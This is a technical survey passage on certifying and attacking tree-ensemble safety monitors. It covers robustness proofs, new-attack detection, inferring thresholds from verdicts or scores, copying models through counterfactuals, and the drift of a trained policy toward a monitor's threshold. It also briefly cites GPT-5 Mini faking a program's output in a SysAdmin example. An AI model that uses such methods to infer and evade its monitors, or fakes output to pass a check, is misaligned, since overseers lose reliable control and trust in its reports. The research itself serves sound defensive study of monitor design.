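| Data | Average radius, exact | Average radius certified | Time per input, exact | Time per input, bound |
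|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes records | 0.049 | 0.042 | 0.061 s | 0.018 s |
| Handwritten digits | 0.011 | 0.011 | 367 s | 5.14 s |
| Web spam | 0.00076 | 0.0005 | 47.2 s | 0.404 s |
| Particle physics | 0.0028 | 0.0022 | 68 min | 1.29 s |

Across all nine, the bound certified between 66% and 100% of the true average radius and ran about 3 to 3,000 times faster. A seemingly faster alternative, letting the integer program's variables take fractional values, performed poorly. On the particle-physics data, it took 50 minutes and certified a radius of only 0.00035.

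When the bound fails to certify a verdict, a real flip may exist within the limit, or the bound may be too loose. More merging can settle which it is, if there is time.

The method also works for boxes that are neither small nor centred on an input. An engineer could hold the distance at 3 metres, let the speed take any value, and have the program check whether the verdict ever changes. Chen and colleagues used this method to find pixels that could take any brightness without affecting how a model classified a digit.

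### Ensembles that are easy to check

Chen and colleagues' method has to work with whatever ensemble the training algorithm produced. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) instead proposes verifiable learning, which means training only ensembles that a program can check quickly.

Their restriction requires thresholds on the same feature in different trees to be more than 2k apart, where k is the largest change the certificate should cover. A reading that can move by k in either direction covers a range 2k wide, so it can cross thresholds in at most one tree. The three voting trees above break this rule for k = 0.3, because the thresholds at 1.8 and 2.2 are only 0.4 apart and the rule requires more than 0.6.

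Under this restriction, the changes that flip different trees involve different features and can't interfere with each other. A program can therefore find the smallest change that flips each tree, sort these changes by size, and combine them from the smallest up until the majority flips. Suppose five trees need changes of 0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.60 and 0.70, the limit k is 0.3, and three trees have to flip. Under L∞, each feature can change by up to 0.3 regardless of the others, so the combined size of the three smallest changes is 0.25 and the verdict can flip. Under L1, the sizes add up to 0.55, which is over the limit, so the verdict is certified.

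Ordinary forests don't meet the condition. In Calzavara and colleagues' data, any two trees from the same forest violated it, because the trees reuse a few important features and often the same thresholds. Their algorithm trains more trees than it needs and adds them one at a time. Where thresholds are too close, it moves them apart by random amounts, and if that fails after a set number of rounds, it discards the tree.

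In most comparisons, the restriction lowered accuracy by at most 0.03. The worst result was on malware data, where a normal forest of 101 trees had an accuracy of 0.98 and the restricted forests had 0.88 or 0.89. The restricted forests were often more robust, though. On images of handwritten 2s and 6s with k = 0.015, 94% of the test images had a correct verdict that no permitted change could flip. For a normal forest of the same size, the figure was between 62% and 72%, and the existing verifier, SILVA, could not narrow that range further in the time allowed. Given more time, SILVA ran for 14,448 seconds on the normal forest and still left 190 images undecided, while checking the restricted forest took 129 seconds.

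This might harm a safety monitor more than the average accuracy suggests. If the threshold is at 5 metres because collisions start at about that distance, moving it to 5.4 or 4.6 to make the proof easier also makes the monitor worse.

Boosted ensembles are harder to check because each tree contributes a different amount to the total. An attacker might prefer a small change to the input that shifts the total a little or a larger one that shifts it a lot. In *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2024) found that under L∞ the problem stays easy if the thresholds are far enough apart. L∞ limits the change to each feature separately, so the program can then pick the most damaging reachable leaf in each tree and add up the effects.

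Under L1, L2 or L0, changes to different trees count toward one shared limit, so the attacker faces a knapsack problem, like choosing the most valuable load under a weight limit. Calzavara and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-hard even with the restriction, although their algorithm was fast in practice. Boosting also seems to reduce the accuracy lost to the restriction. Under L∞ the restricted models were as accurate as normal ones on all three data sets, and under L0 and L1 their accuracy was at most 0.03 lower. The researchers suggest this is because each boosted tree can make up for the weaknesses of earlier ones.

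The new method was often much faster than SILVA, but not always. Under L∞ with the largest change allowed, it checked 500 web-spam examples in 4 seconds, while SILVA took 2,142 seconds on a normal model of the same size. In one test on handwritten digits, SILVA took 1 second and the new method took 13.

### From single inputs to the whole input space

An engineer can infer little from one input's certificate about how the model handles other inputs. Researchers therefore check a whole test set and report the share of examples on which the model is robust, meaning that its verdict is both correct and stable. The definition requires correctness because a monitor that passes everything is stable on every input but useless.

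Even this share depends on which examples are in the test set. *Beyond Robustness* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2021) measured the robustness of forests with seven trees on 100 slightly altered copies of each of three test sets. On breast-cancer records, when each feature could shift by at most 0.07, a standard forest was robust on 90.4% to 95.6% of the examples across the copies. Its accuracy varied much less, from 94.1% to 95.6%.

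Calzavara and colleagues propose a stricter measure, resilience, which requires the model to be robust on an example and stable at every point in a small neighbourhood around it. Their program first analyses the model, without test data, to map the parts of the feature space where a permitted change could flip the verdict. For an ensemble, it starts with the areas where individual trees are unstable, divides them into smaller pieces, and discards any piece on which the whole ensemble is stable. The map may mark a stable area as unstable, but never the reverse. An engineer could also use the map while the monitor is running, by withholding the verdict whenever an input falls in an area marked unstable.

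Resilience still covers only inputs near the test data, while sensitivity concerns every possible input. A model is sensitive to a chosen feature if two inputs that differ only in that feature can get very different outputs. For the robot, battery charge would be a good feature to check, since it should have little effect on whether the robot is about to hit someone. Earlier programs looked for one such pair, but a single pair may be an oddity, so recent methods measure how common such pairs are.

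Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, count regions, which are the cells of the grid formed by all the trees' thresholds. In their small example, two trees have two thresholds on each of two features, which gives nine cells. They count the cells whose output differs by more than 80 from that of a cell across one threshold of the first feature. Two of the nine cells qualify, with outputs of −15 and 70.

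Real ensembles have too many cells to list. The researchers' program, XCount, splits the problem into smaller ones by fixing the values of the chosen features, removes the branches that those values rule out, and estimates the total by sampling. In their experiments, each estimate had at least a 90% chance of being within 10% of the true count. XCount finished 1,552 of 3,194 test problems within half an hour each, and the next best program finished 721. When the ensemble had more than 400 thresholds, XCount finished fewer than half of the problems. Naik and colleagues found that stronger regularization, a penalty during training that discourages extra splits, reduced the number of sensitive regions and barely affected accuracy.

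*Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2025) measures volume instead. Its program, BoxQTE, looks for pairs of boxes with opposite verdicts and finds the part of one box that lies within the permitted change of the other. In the three-leaf tree, suppose distances run from 0 to 10 metres, speeds run from 0 to 5 metres per second, and each may change by up to 0.5. The whole space has an area of 50, and the flagging box has an area of 20. A permitted change can remove the flag in an area of 4.25 inside that box and add one in an area of 4.75 just outside it. The verdict can therefore be flipped in 9/50, or 18%, of the space.

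BoxQTE can also bound the stable share before it finishes. If it had examined only the flagging box, it would have found that 15.75 of the 50 units are stable and 4.25 are not, so the stable share must be between 31.5% and 91.5%. Examining the rest would narrow this to the true figure, 82%.

Zhao and colleagues tested BoxQTE on boosted models with 50 trees of depth 3, using data about people, such as income and credit records. It found the exact answer in all 25 tests, taking 131 seconds on average. Three versions of an older approach, which repeatedly splits the input space in two, found the exact answer in 5 to 9 of the tests within the ten-minute limit. In a bank's marketing model, changing only the client's age could flip the verdict on about 8% of the input space. The number of boxes usually grows exponentially with the size of the ensemble, so BoxQTE probably still can't handle much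 larger monitors.

Neither measure depends on where an agent goes. XCount weights a narrow cell between two close thresholds the same as a huge outer cell, and BoxQTE weights every unit of volume equally. A trained policy may visit only a tiny part of the space. If training moves the policy toward an unstable area, that area could contain most of its visits even if it makes up only 1% of the volume.

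### A certified monitor that misses new attacks

*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) tested what these proofs leave out. It compared four detectors that classify network traffic as normal or malicious: a random forest of 100 trees, an XGBoost model of 300 trees, and two neural networks. Zaro originally planned to use slightly altered versions of known attacks as a stand-in for new ones, and included unfamiliar attacks only to check that the stand-in was realistic. The altered attacks turned out to be a poor stand-in, and this mismatch became the subject of the paper.

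The data came from a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a widely used benchmark, and comprised about 1.7 million traffic records after cleaning. Each record, or flow, summarizes one connection in 82 features, such as its duration and the sizes of its packets. The attacks belong to six families, including attempts to overload a server, guess passwords and scan for open ports. Zaro set each detector's alarm threshold to flag about 1% of normal traffic and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. Each of the four detectors caught at least 99.9% of new examples of familiar attacks.

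Zaro then altered the attacks to try to hide them. Only 42 of the features could change, because an attacker controls what its own machine sends but not how the victim's machine responds. The main limit on these changes was 0.2 standard deviations on a logarithmic scale, which allows a typical feature to roughly double. Zaro used several search methods, including one designed for trees, and also ran Kantchelian and colleagues' exact program on up to 200 flows per family and seed.

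The exact program certified that at least 99.8% of the attacks would still trigger the random forest's alarm, and for XGBoost the figure rounded to 100%. Even at 0.5, where a typical feature can change fivefold, the certified minimum was 98.8% for the forest and 99.3% for XGBoost.

This result looks very different from Rajhans and Khawarev's, in which small changes ruined some forests' accuracy on network data. The data sets and models differ, and Rajhans and Khawarev also let their searches alter any feature, whereas the attacker here could alter only some. Zaro suspects that many of the trees' splits use features the attacker couldn't alter, but did not test this.

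For the second part of the study, Zaro removed one attack family from the training data, retrained the detectors, and measured how much of the missing family they caught. Repeating this for all six families gave these detection rates:

| Family missing from training | Test flows per seed | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 5,000 | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
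| Distributed denial of service | 5,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Port scan | 2,309 | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Password guessing | 2,080 | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Botnet | 221 | 94.0% | 20.6% | 28.5% | 17.6% |
| Web attack | 32 | 58.8% | 8.7% | 16.3% | 6.2% |
| Average of the six | | 76.2% | 40.2% | 25.8% | 22.8% |

XGBoost was certified on nearly every known attack, but it missed about 90% of port scans and 96% of password guessing when it had not trained on them. Every detector caught the distributed denial-of-service attacks, probably because they resemble the ordinary ones that were still in the training data. The two tree models had the same worst-case detection rate on altered attacks, 99.7%, but the forest caught nearly twice as many unfamiliar attacks on average.

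Some of these averages combine very different results. The forest caught more than 80% of unfamiliar port scans with two of the random seeds and less than 26% with the other three, so the result depended heavily on which flows were in the training sample. The botnet and web-attack figures are based on too few flows to interpret individually. Weighting the families by number of test flows raises the averages to 85.1% for the forest and 70.0% for XGBoost, because the two largest families were easy to detect.

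The gap between robustness and detection of new attacks remained in every check. When Zaro trained on earlier traffic and tested on later traffic, the forest caught 69.6% of unfamiliar attacks and XGBoost caught 37.2%. On a second data set, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the figures were higher (83.3% and 71.0%) but still well below the robustness scores of over 99%. Most of the altered flows in the main experiment were internally inconsistent, for example because the bytes per second no longer matched the total bytes and the duration. Correcting this barely changed the results.

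Two anomaly detectors did worse, catching 10.5% and 4.6% on average. They were trained only on normal traffic, so every attack was new to them. Retraining the tree models to recognize each family separately, and to raise an alarm when they had low confidence that traffic was normal, increased XGBoost's average to 52.7% but lowered the forest's to 67.0%.

AUROC, a common summary statistic, would have hidden the problem. It is the probability that a detector gives a random attack a higher score than a random piece of normal traffic. XGBoost had a high AUROC of 0.949 for unfamiliar port scans, but it caught only 10% of them. Most of the scans scored higher than most normal traffic but still fell below the alarm threshold, which was set so that only the most unusual 1% of normal traffic would exceed it.

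### Stable verdicts far from the training data

Zaro's exact search covered small changes to known attacks, and a port scan isn't a small change to any of the other attacks. A monitored agent can go beyond the certified range in the same way, because a long training run can move its policy far from the behaviour in the monitor's training data. The problem may be worse with an agent, because training against a monitor favours whatever the monitor misses, whereas nobody had designed the unfamiliar attacks in Zaro's experiment to fool its detectors. Network traffic is only a rough analogy for an agent's behaviour, so the experiment's detection rates shouldn't be applied to agents.

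The structure of trees makes this problem easy to overlook. Thresholds are finite, so the outermost leaves extend forever and give confident verdicts on inputs unlike anything in the training data. The three-leaf tree learned from slow robots. If a robot learns to drive at 12 metres per second, the tree passes it at 9 metres from an obstacle, even though a robot that brakes at 3 metres per second squared needs 24 metres to stop. This wrong verdict has a certified radius of 4, because the nearest flagging leaf is 4 metres away. The correct flag for the earlier robot, at 4.7 metres and 2.2 metres per second, had a radius of only 0.3.

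Proofs can find this sort of hole if an engineer checks a dangerous region instead of a test example. Chen and colleagues' method accepts any box, so the engineer could check whether the tree ever passes a robot moving faster than 4 metres per second within 10 metres of an obstacle. For the three-leaf tree, the program would immediately find that it does. But someone has to think of fast robots and decide which speeds are dangerous, which they could not have learned from the tree's training data. When nobody can describe the danger in advance, Zaro's test is an easy alternative. The engineer leaves one kind of violation out of the training data, retrains the monitor, and counts how many violations of that kind it catches.

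## Inferring the monitor's rules from its feedback

Exact searches and proofs require a full description of the trees. Someone without that description can only try inputs and see what the monitor returns.

For a single threshold, a few answers are enough. Suppose a monitor reads one number between 0 and 1 and flags anything above a hidden threshold of 0.37. A searcher first tries 0.5, which the monitor flags, so the threshold must be lower. The monitor passes 0.25, so the threshold lies between 0.25 and 0.5. Each further trial at the middle of the remaining interval halves it. After ten answers the interval is 1/1,024 wide, so the searcher knows the threshold to within a thousandth. Ten more answers narrow it to about a millionth. In general, finding a threshold to within ε on a scale of length b takes this many answers:

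log₂(b/ε)

Ten yes-or-no verdicts can distinguish only 1,024 cases, so no method that uses verdicts alone can guarantee locating a threshold to much better than a thousandth of its range in ten trials. Picking values at random takes far more trials. The gap around the threshold after n random trials averages about 2/n of the range, so narrowing it to a thousandth takes about 2,000 trials.

The delivery robot's original tree has a distance threshold of 5 metres and two speed thresholds, 1 metre per second for near obstacles and 4 for far ones. If distances run from 0 to 10 metres, the agent can find the distance threshold to the nearest centimetre with ten trials at 2 metres per second. It can find the two speed thresholds to a similar precision with ten trials at a distance of 3 metres and ten more at 8 metres, for 30 trials in all.

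This assumes that the searcher knows how the tree is laid out. Otherwise, the searcher can't rule out a further split from verdicts alone. At 8 metres, the monitor passes the robot at 1 metre per second and at 3, but it might still flag speeds between 1.50 and 1.52, and the searcher would discover this only by trying a speed in that range. The problem grows quickly with the number of features. If a monitor reads 20 yes-or-no features and flags exactly one combination of them, each pass rules out only one of 1,048,576 combinations.

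### Path-finding with scores

A score reveals more about a tree's rules than a verdict does, because it often identifies the leaf an input reached. A tree gives the same value to every input in a leaf, so if no two leaves share a value, each value identifies one leaf. Many online prediction services return a confidence value with each answer. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) used these values to reconstruct decision trees with a method they call path-finding.

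Suppose the robot's tree returns a risk score, and its four leaves have scores of 0.03, 0.91, 0.01 and 0.84. The method can start anywhere, for instance at 8 metres and 2 metres per second, where the score is 0.01. It keeps the speed fixed and tests both ends of the distance scale. The score at 0 metres is 0.91, so there must be a split between 0 and 8 metres, and a binary search finds it at 5 metres. The method then keeps the distance at 8 metres and varies the speed, which reveals a split at 4 metres per second and a leaf with a score of 0.84. These two splits define the first leaf's box, and there are now two new leaves to explore. Starting from the leaf with a score of 0.91, the method finds the split at 1 metre per second and the last leaf. It stops once it has explored the leaf for every score the tree has returned.

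Leaf names also solve the problem of hidden splits. A leaf is a box, so if two inputs that differ in one feature land in the same leaf, every input between them does too. If the two inputs are only known to share a verdict, an input between them may still get a different one.

For a tree with m leaves and d numerical features, the cost is at most on the order of

m × d × m × log₂(b/ε)

because the method searches along d features from each of the m leaves, and each of those lines can cross up to m thresholds. For yes-or-no features the cost falls to about m × d. The tree that flags one combination of 20 features can be a chain of 20 splits with 21 leaves. Path-finding would need roughly 420 queries if every leaf had its own score, compared with up to a million for a search that sees only verdicts.

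Tramèr and colleagues tested the method on eight trees that users of BigML, a prediction service, had made public. They also tested a version that leaves some features blank. When BigML reaches a split on a blank feature, it stops there, returns the value stored at that point and names the missing feature, so this version can rebuild the tree from the top down. These are five of the results, where agreement means the share of test inputs on which the copy matches the original:

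| What the tree predicts | Leaves | Distinct leaf names | Queries, full inputs | Agreement | Queries, blanks allowed | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan risk | 26 | 25 | 1,722 | 100% | 1,150 | 100% |
| Medical charges | 49 | 49 | 5,966 | 100% | 1,788 | 100% |
| Steak preference | 193 | 28 | 3,652 | 92.45% | 4,013 | 100% |
| Email spam | 219 | 78 | 42,324 | 87.20% | 21,808 | 99.70% |
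| US state, from tax records | 318 | 318 | 101,057 | 100% | 29,609 | 100% |

The copies are exact when every leaf has its own name. When leaves share names, the method can miss a split because both sides look the same. This made the search of the steak tree shorter and worse, since it never reached many of the leaves. A robot's monitor would normally receive all its features, so the columns for full inputs are more relevant to it.

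Trees take more queries to copy than simpler models. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2022) calls path-finding the least efficient of the attacks it had described up to that point, at 66 to 317 queries per parameter with complete inputs and 44 to 91 with inputs that leave some features blank. A logistic regression, which computes its score from a weighted sum of d features, takes only d + 1 queries in total. Tramèr and colleagues copied such models with 41 queries on average.

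Coarser scores make path-finding harder because more leaves share the same score. Rounding the confidence values to three or four decimal places severely weakened the attack on most of the classification trees, though on two of them it didn't weaken until the values were rounded to two places. Tramèr and colleagues did not try to copy trees from verdicts alone. The best earlier method they knew of for doing so handles only yes-or-no features, and the work it takes can double with each extra level of the tree. They also suspected that random forests would be harder to copy, but had not tested any.

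### Reconstruction from the nearest flip

*From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) presents a later method that does copy forests, using more informative feedback called counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual explanation gives a similar input that would have received a different verdict, such as "the robot would have passed at 5 metres". Companies use these explanations to show rejected loan applicants what they could change. The method assumes an oracle that returns the nearest input with a different verdict within any region the searcher chooses, or reports that the region contains none.

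Their algorithm starts with the whole feature space as one region. It queries the oracle from the centre of the region, cuts the region in two at the value that the oracle changed, and repeats this in each part. When the oracle finds no input with a different verdict in a region, that region becomes a leaf of the copy.

Suppose the robot's distances run from 0 to 11 metres and its speeds from 0 to 6 metres per second. The centre, at 5.5 metres and 3 metres per second, passes. The nearest flagged point is just below 5 metres, so the first cut is at 5. When queried at the centre of the near region, the oracle returns a speed of 1, and at the centre of the far region it returns a speed just above 4. Four more calls confirm that each remaining region has a single verdict. These seven calls reproduce the tree exactly, whereas the earlier 30 verdicts gave only approximate thresholds and were useful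 only because the tree's layout was already known.

The copy is guaranteed to agree with the original on every possible input, although its internal structure may differ. The guarantee covers forests because any forest's verdicts can also come from one large tree. The number of calls depends on how the thresholds combine. If a tree has n thresholds that all concern one feature, the algorithm needs 2n + 1 calls. In the worst case, with sᵢ thresholds on feature i, the formula in the paper simplifies to

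2 × (s₁ + 1) × (s₂ + 1) × … × (sₘ + 1) − 1

The product is the number of cells in the grid that the thresholds form. With 20 thresholds on one feature, the algorithm makes 41 calls. With ten on each of two features, it may need 241. In the worst case, every cell's verdict differs from its neighbours', like the colours on a chessboard, so the algorithm can't infer any verdict from the others and has to visit every cell. Six features with ten thresholds each would give 1.8 million cells and need about 3.5 million calls. Khouna and colleagues proved that no other method that repeatedly divides the space in this way can do better in the worst case.

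Their experiments were far from this limit. They copied forests trained on COMPAS, a data set about criminal defendants, and averaged the results over five runs:

| Trees in the forest | Splits and leaves in total | Calls to copy it exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 487 | 74 |
| 25 | 4,569 | 139 |
| 50 | 9,151 | 148 |
| 75 | 5,691 | 95 |
| 100 | 6,855 | 130 |

Adding trees to a forest hardly increased the number of queries needed, because large forests contain a lot of redundancy. But the study tested forests only on data with five features, three yes-or-no and two whole-number, which leaves little room for complicated boundaries. For single trees, the algorithm usually needed far fewer queries than path-finding, but its advantage shrank for large trees on the two data sets with more than 40 features.

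The oracle is also a strong assumption. In the experiments, the oracle was a solver with the complete model, much like Kantchelian and colleagues' exact program, and anyone who can run such a solver already has the rules. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that deployed services rarely offer explanations confined to a region the user chooses.

### What other explanations reveal

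Ordinary explanations can still reveal a great deal. The trees that explain Rieder and colleagues' shield show the operator that only braking is safe below 5 metres, which reveals a threshold. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations and found no type of explanation that was always dangerous. For example, a gradient can reveal all of a linear model's weights in one query, but a tree's gradient is zero almost everywhere. Counterfactuals locate a boundary directly, while lists of the most important features only help an attacker decide where to look next.

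Magara and colleagues tested how much such suggestions help, starting from an attack that uses LIME, a popular explanation tool that lists the influential features and the range each value falls in. Across six data sets and five kinds of model, using LIME's ranking to choose which features to vary worked no better overall than choosing at random. Using the ranges raised agreement with the original model by up to 41 percentage points. But by default the edges of these ranges are quartiles of the background data, so an attacker with similar data can compute them without LIME.

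The researchers then built an attack that uses no explanations. It computes its own ranges, spreads its queries widely, and finds boundaries by taking two inputs with opposite verdicts and repeatedly testing the midpoint. On models with continuous features, its copies agreed with the original 16.3 percentage points more often than the older attack's copies did when the service withheld the ranges. But the attack needed the model's probabilities, some data from the same field, and a correct guess about the type of model, so the result doesn't show that verdicts alone would be enough.

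Agreement figures like these depend on the inputs used to measure them. Oksuz and colleagues point out that ordinary test data can miss branches that few real inputs reach, and they recommend testing on inputs drawn from the whole input space as well. Random inputs can also miss errors that show up on real data. The copy of the spam tree made from full inputs matched the original on 100% of random inputs but only 87% of real emails.

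### Adapting without a copy of the rules

An agent in training doesn't need a copy of the monitor. Policy-gradient methods, a common family of reinforcement-learning algorithms, sample actions from the policy, then make the ones that scored better than average more likely and the others less likely. In a simple version, the policy keeps one number, a preference, for each action and turns these preferences into probabilities. On average, an update changes each preference by

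step size × probability of the action × (reward of the action − average reward)

Suppose the robot is 3 metres from a shelf, where the tree flags speeds above 1 metre per second. It can drive at 0.5, 0.9 or 1.5 metres per second, earns 10 points for each metre per second, and loses 20 points for a flag, so the three speeds score 5, 9 and −5. If the robot is equally likely to choose each speed at first, its average score is 3. With a step size of 0.1, one average update changes the probabilities to 35%, 40% and 25%. After many more updates, the robot nearly always drives at 0.9 metres per second.

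The policy consists of three preferences, none of which records the threshold. If the threshold had been 1.4 instead of 1, the rewards and training would have been identical. A larger policy, such as a neural network, might learn to represent the threshold, but the method doesn't require it.

Adapting to the monitor also takes less information than copying it. A copy has to cover every leaf, while the robot learns only about the leaves it visits and doesn't need the rest. Tramèr and colleagues similarly note that, for human attackers, extracting a model seems harder than evading it, both in theory and in practice.

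Several things slow this kind of learning:

- **Rare flags.** If one episode in 10,000 triggers a flag, a batch of 1,000 episodes has a 90% chance of containing none, and the policy learns nothing about what triggers it. This delays learning to avoid flags. It does not delay learning a harmful behaviour that earns reward and never triggers one.
- **Delay.** When an alarm arrives at the end of a 200-step episode, the simplest methods make all 200 actions less likely, even if only one of them caused the alarm. The policy needs many episodes before the effects on the other 199 average out.
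- **Noise.** If two actions differ by 1 point on average and random variation has a standard deviation of 10 points, it takes about 800 trials of each before the difference is twice its standard error. Binary search suffers too. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that ten in a row are right is only 35%.
- **Features the agent can't vary.** The robot can't choose where people stand or how heavily staff load it, just as the attackers in Zaro's experiment could alter only some features of their traffic.

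A policy also mostly tries actions close to those it already takes, and it tries fewer alternatives as it becomes more certain, so it may never find a distant region that the monitor wrongly passes. A binary search, by contrast, can jump to the middle of the scale. All these obstacles increase the number of episodes needed, which matters a great deal for a physical robot but much less in a fast simulator.

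### Keeping the rules secret

Hiding a monitor's rules does not stop an agent from inferring them from feedback. The robot in the last example saw only the tree's penalties, so hiding the tree would have made no difference. Secrecy does help against an agent that could otherwise read the rules. In the example from *SysAdmin*, GPT-5 Mini would have had a harder time faking the program's output without the test file. Secrecy also makes it harder for a person to plan an evasion in advance.

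Limits on feedback have the same problem. To protect models from copying, Khouna and colleagues suggest limiting how often a user may query the explanation service, restricting the regions it covers and auditing the queries. These limits don't suit a monitor that supplies a training reward, because training requires thousands or millions of its verdicts. A rule remains secret in the sense that matters here only if its verdicts never affect training or the choice between trained agents.

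Hiding a rule can even backfire. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) studied this in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, using a model of strategic classification, in which people change their features to get a better verdict from a classifier. Applicants, such as people seeking loans, arrive one at a time. A decision-maker accepts or rejects each one and then learns whether the applicant deserved acceptance. A manipulation graph lists which features each applicant can switch to. In the usual version, applicants see the current rule before switching. In the hidden version, they know only past rules and respond to a weighted average of them, in which a rule's weight shrinks by a factor γ with each round.

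Suppose applicants who deserve acceptance can switch to either of two profiles, left or right. The decision-maker has long accepted the left profile, then discovers that the correct rule accepts only the right one and adopts it. If applicants can see the new rule, they switch to the right profile immediately. If they can't, they keep choosing the left one, and the decision-maker keeps wrongly rejecting them, until the new rule outweighs the old ones in the average. This takes seven rounds with γ = 0.9 and 69 with γ = 0.99.

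Hiding the rule also makes it harder for the decision-maker to learn. Applicants who know the rule have no reason to change their profiles if they would fail anyway, so a rejected profile is a true one. When the rule is hidden, applicants may change their profiles and still fail, and the decision-maker can't tell which of several profiles they started from. Shao and colleagues call the largest number of such starting points k_in. They prove that hiding the rule can multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ) in some settings and by k_in in others. Their algorithm limits the increase to roughly the product of the two, apart from a logarithmic factor. With γ = 0.9 and five possible starting points, that product is about 50, before the logarithmic factor.

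These are worst-case results, so they don't show that secrecy always does harm. They also count every wrong verdict equally, and the mistakes in the example are all rejections of people who should have been accepted. The equivalent for a safety monitor is a false alarm, which engineers may accept more readily than a missed danger.

### Making the rules random

Changing the monitor's rule at random adds noise that slows learning, but the robot can still learn the average penalty as well as it could learn a fixed one. Suppose the monitor draws a new distance threshold for every episode, anywhere from 4.5 to 5.5 metres, and a flag deducts 20 points. A robot that stays at 5.2 metres is flagged in 30% of episodes and loses 6 points on average. Standard training raises the average total reward, so the random threshold works like a fixed penalty that rises smoothly from 5.5 metres inward. Similarly,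 picking one of ten monitors at random for each episode gives the robot the same average penalty as running all ten and applying a tenth of each penalty.

Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, analyse randomness in the same applicant model. They measure regret, the number of mistakes beyond those of the best fixed rule. If applicants see which rule the decision-maker has drawn before they change their features, the average regret per round can shrink toward zero. If they know only the probability of each rule, regret may keep growing in proportion to the number of rounds, as Ahmadi and colleagues had shown earlier. Hutton and colleagues therefore study only the case in which applicants see the draw.

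Even then, randomness helps less than one might hope. When some rule in the decision-maker's set makes no mistakes, Hutton and colleagues prove a lower bound of this order for every method, random or not:

the smaller of √(T × D) and D × Δ

Here T is the number of rounds, Δ is the largest number of profiles an applicant can switch to, and D is the Littlestone dimension, which measures how hard the set of rules is to learn without manipulation. The second term matches the known lower bound for methods without randomness. If D is 1 and Δ is 100, randomness can reduce the order of growth only during about the first 10,000 rounds.

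In the more realistic case where no rule is perfect, a randomized method has regret on the order of √(T × log n) for T rounds and n candidate rules, which matches the best possible rate without manipulation. Ignoring constant factors, its regret for a million rounds and 1,000 rules is about 2,600, compared with about 67,000 for the previous best method of this kind.

The method achieves this partly by accepting every applicant in a small share of rounds, about one in 380 when there are a million rounds and 1,000 rules. Applicants then have no reason to change their features, so the decision-maker sees the true ones. A lender can absorb a few bad loans, but a safety monitor using this method would sometimes let every action through. That is tolerable in a simulator but hard to justify around people.

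### From applicants to a trained policy

Some features of these models fit a trained policy well. If engineers keep revising a monitor during training, past penalties still affect the policy, with recent ones usually counting for more, much like applicants who respond to a weighted average of past rules. If the monitor draws a random rule for each episode and the policy can't observe the draw, the policy responds to how likely each rule is. This is the case where regret may keep growing, so Hutton and colleagues' more favourable results don't apply to it.

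Other assumptions fit safety monitors poorly. Both papers assume that the decision-maker knows the manipulation graph, but engineers rarely know in advance which states a policy will learn to reach. Both also assume that the decision-maker learns the correct answer after every round, but a monitor's designers may not learn of a missed harm until much later, if at all. And an applicant's true merit stays the same when the profile changes, whereas a robot that slows down to avoid a flag may really have become safer.

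The applicants in the main results also choose the best available response at once, whereas a policy improves by trial and error. Shao and colleagues briefly consider applicants who learn this way, using standard algorithms that favour whatever has worked best on average but sometimes choose something else. They construct a case with only two candidate rules, one of them perfect, in which the decision-maker's mistakes grow without limit as the rounds continue. The applicants never entirely stop trying the second-best option, so some of them receive a wrong verdict even under the perfect rule.

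## Why training under a threshold moves a policy toward it

Training under a monitor is a constrained maximization of reward over the policies the monitor approves. If reward keeps rising up to a threshold, the approved behaviour with the highest reward is at that threshold. The policy's behaviour can then become much more harmful during training, even though the monitor's verdicts have not changed.

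### The best approved behaviour

Let x be a delivery robot's speed as a share of its maximum, from 0 to 1. The reward for a trip is x, because faster trips deliver more, and the harm is the probability of an accident on the trip:

harm(x) = 0.1 × x⁴

The monitor has one split and flags speeds above 0.8. Suppose the engineers tested it on a robot that chose every speed equally often. The average harm over the approved speeds was

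0.1 × 0.8⁴ / 5 = 0.0082

or about one accident in 122 trips. After training, the robot drives at 0.8 on every trip. The harm there is 0.1 × 0.8⁴ = 0.041, or one accident in 24 trips. That is five times the average the engineers measured, and the robot has broken no rule.

The factor of five comes from the shape of the harm curve. If harm is proportional to the nth power of speed, moving to the boundary multiplies it by n + 1, so harm that was simply proportional to speed would only double. The drift therefore matters most when harm rises steeply near the threshold, and that steep rise is often why engineers put the threshold there.

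Some monitors allow a certain number of flags. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies policies whose expected total cost, such as a count of flags, must stay below a limit. It proves that the best permitted policy uses its whole allowance if every policy with the highest unrestricted reward would exceed the limit. If a permitted policy left some of its allowance unused, mixing in a small share of an unrestricted best policy would raise the average reward and still respect the limit, so that permitted policy could not be the best. If our robot may trigger a flag on 5% of trips, its best policy is to drive at full speed on 5% of them and at 0.8 on the rest, which gives an average harm of 0.044.

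Actual training may not reach the limit. The proof covers all possible policies in a finite environment, but a particular neural network may be unable to represent the best one. Fan and colleagues also note that standard gradient-based methods often settle inside the limit. They regard the unused allowance as a missed opportunity, so their algorithm steers the policy toward the limit from either side. This makes sense if the cost measures the real danger, but it can increase harm if the cost comes from a flawed monitor.

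### Noise and the size of the penalty

Now suppose the speed sensor has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.02, and each flag costs 5 points. The robot's average score is

score(x) = x − 5 × P(reading above 0.8)

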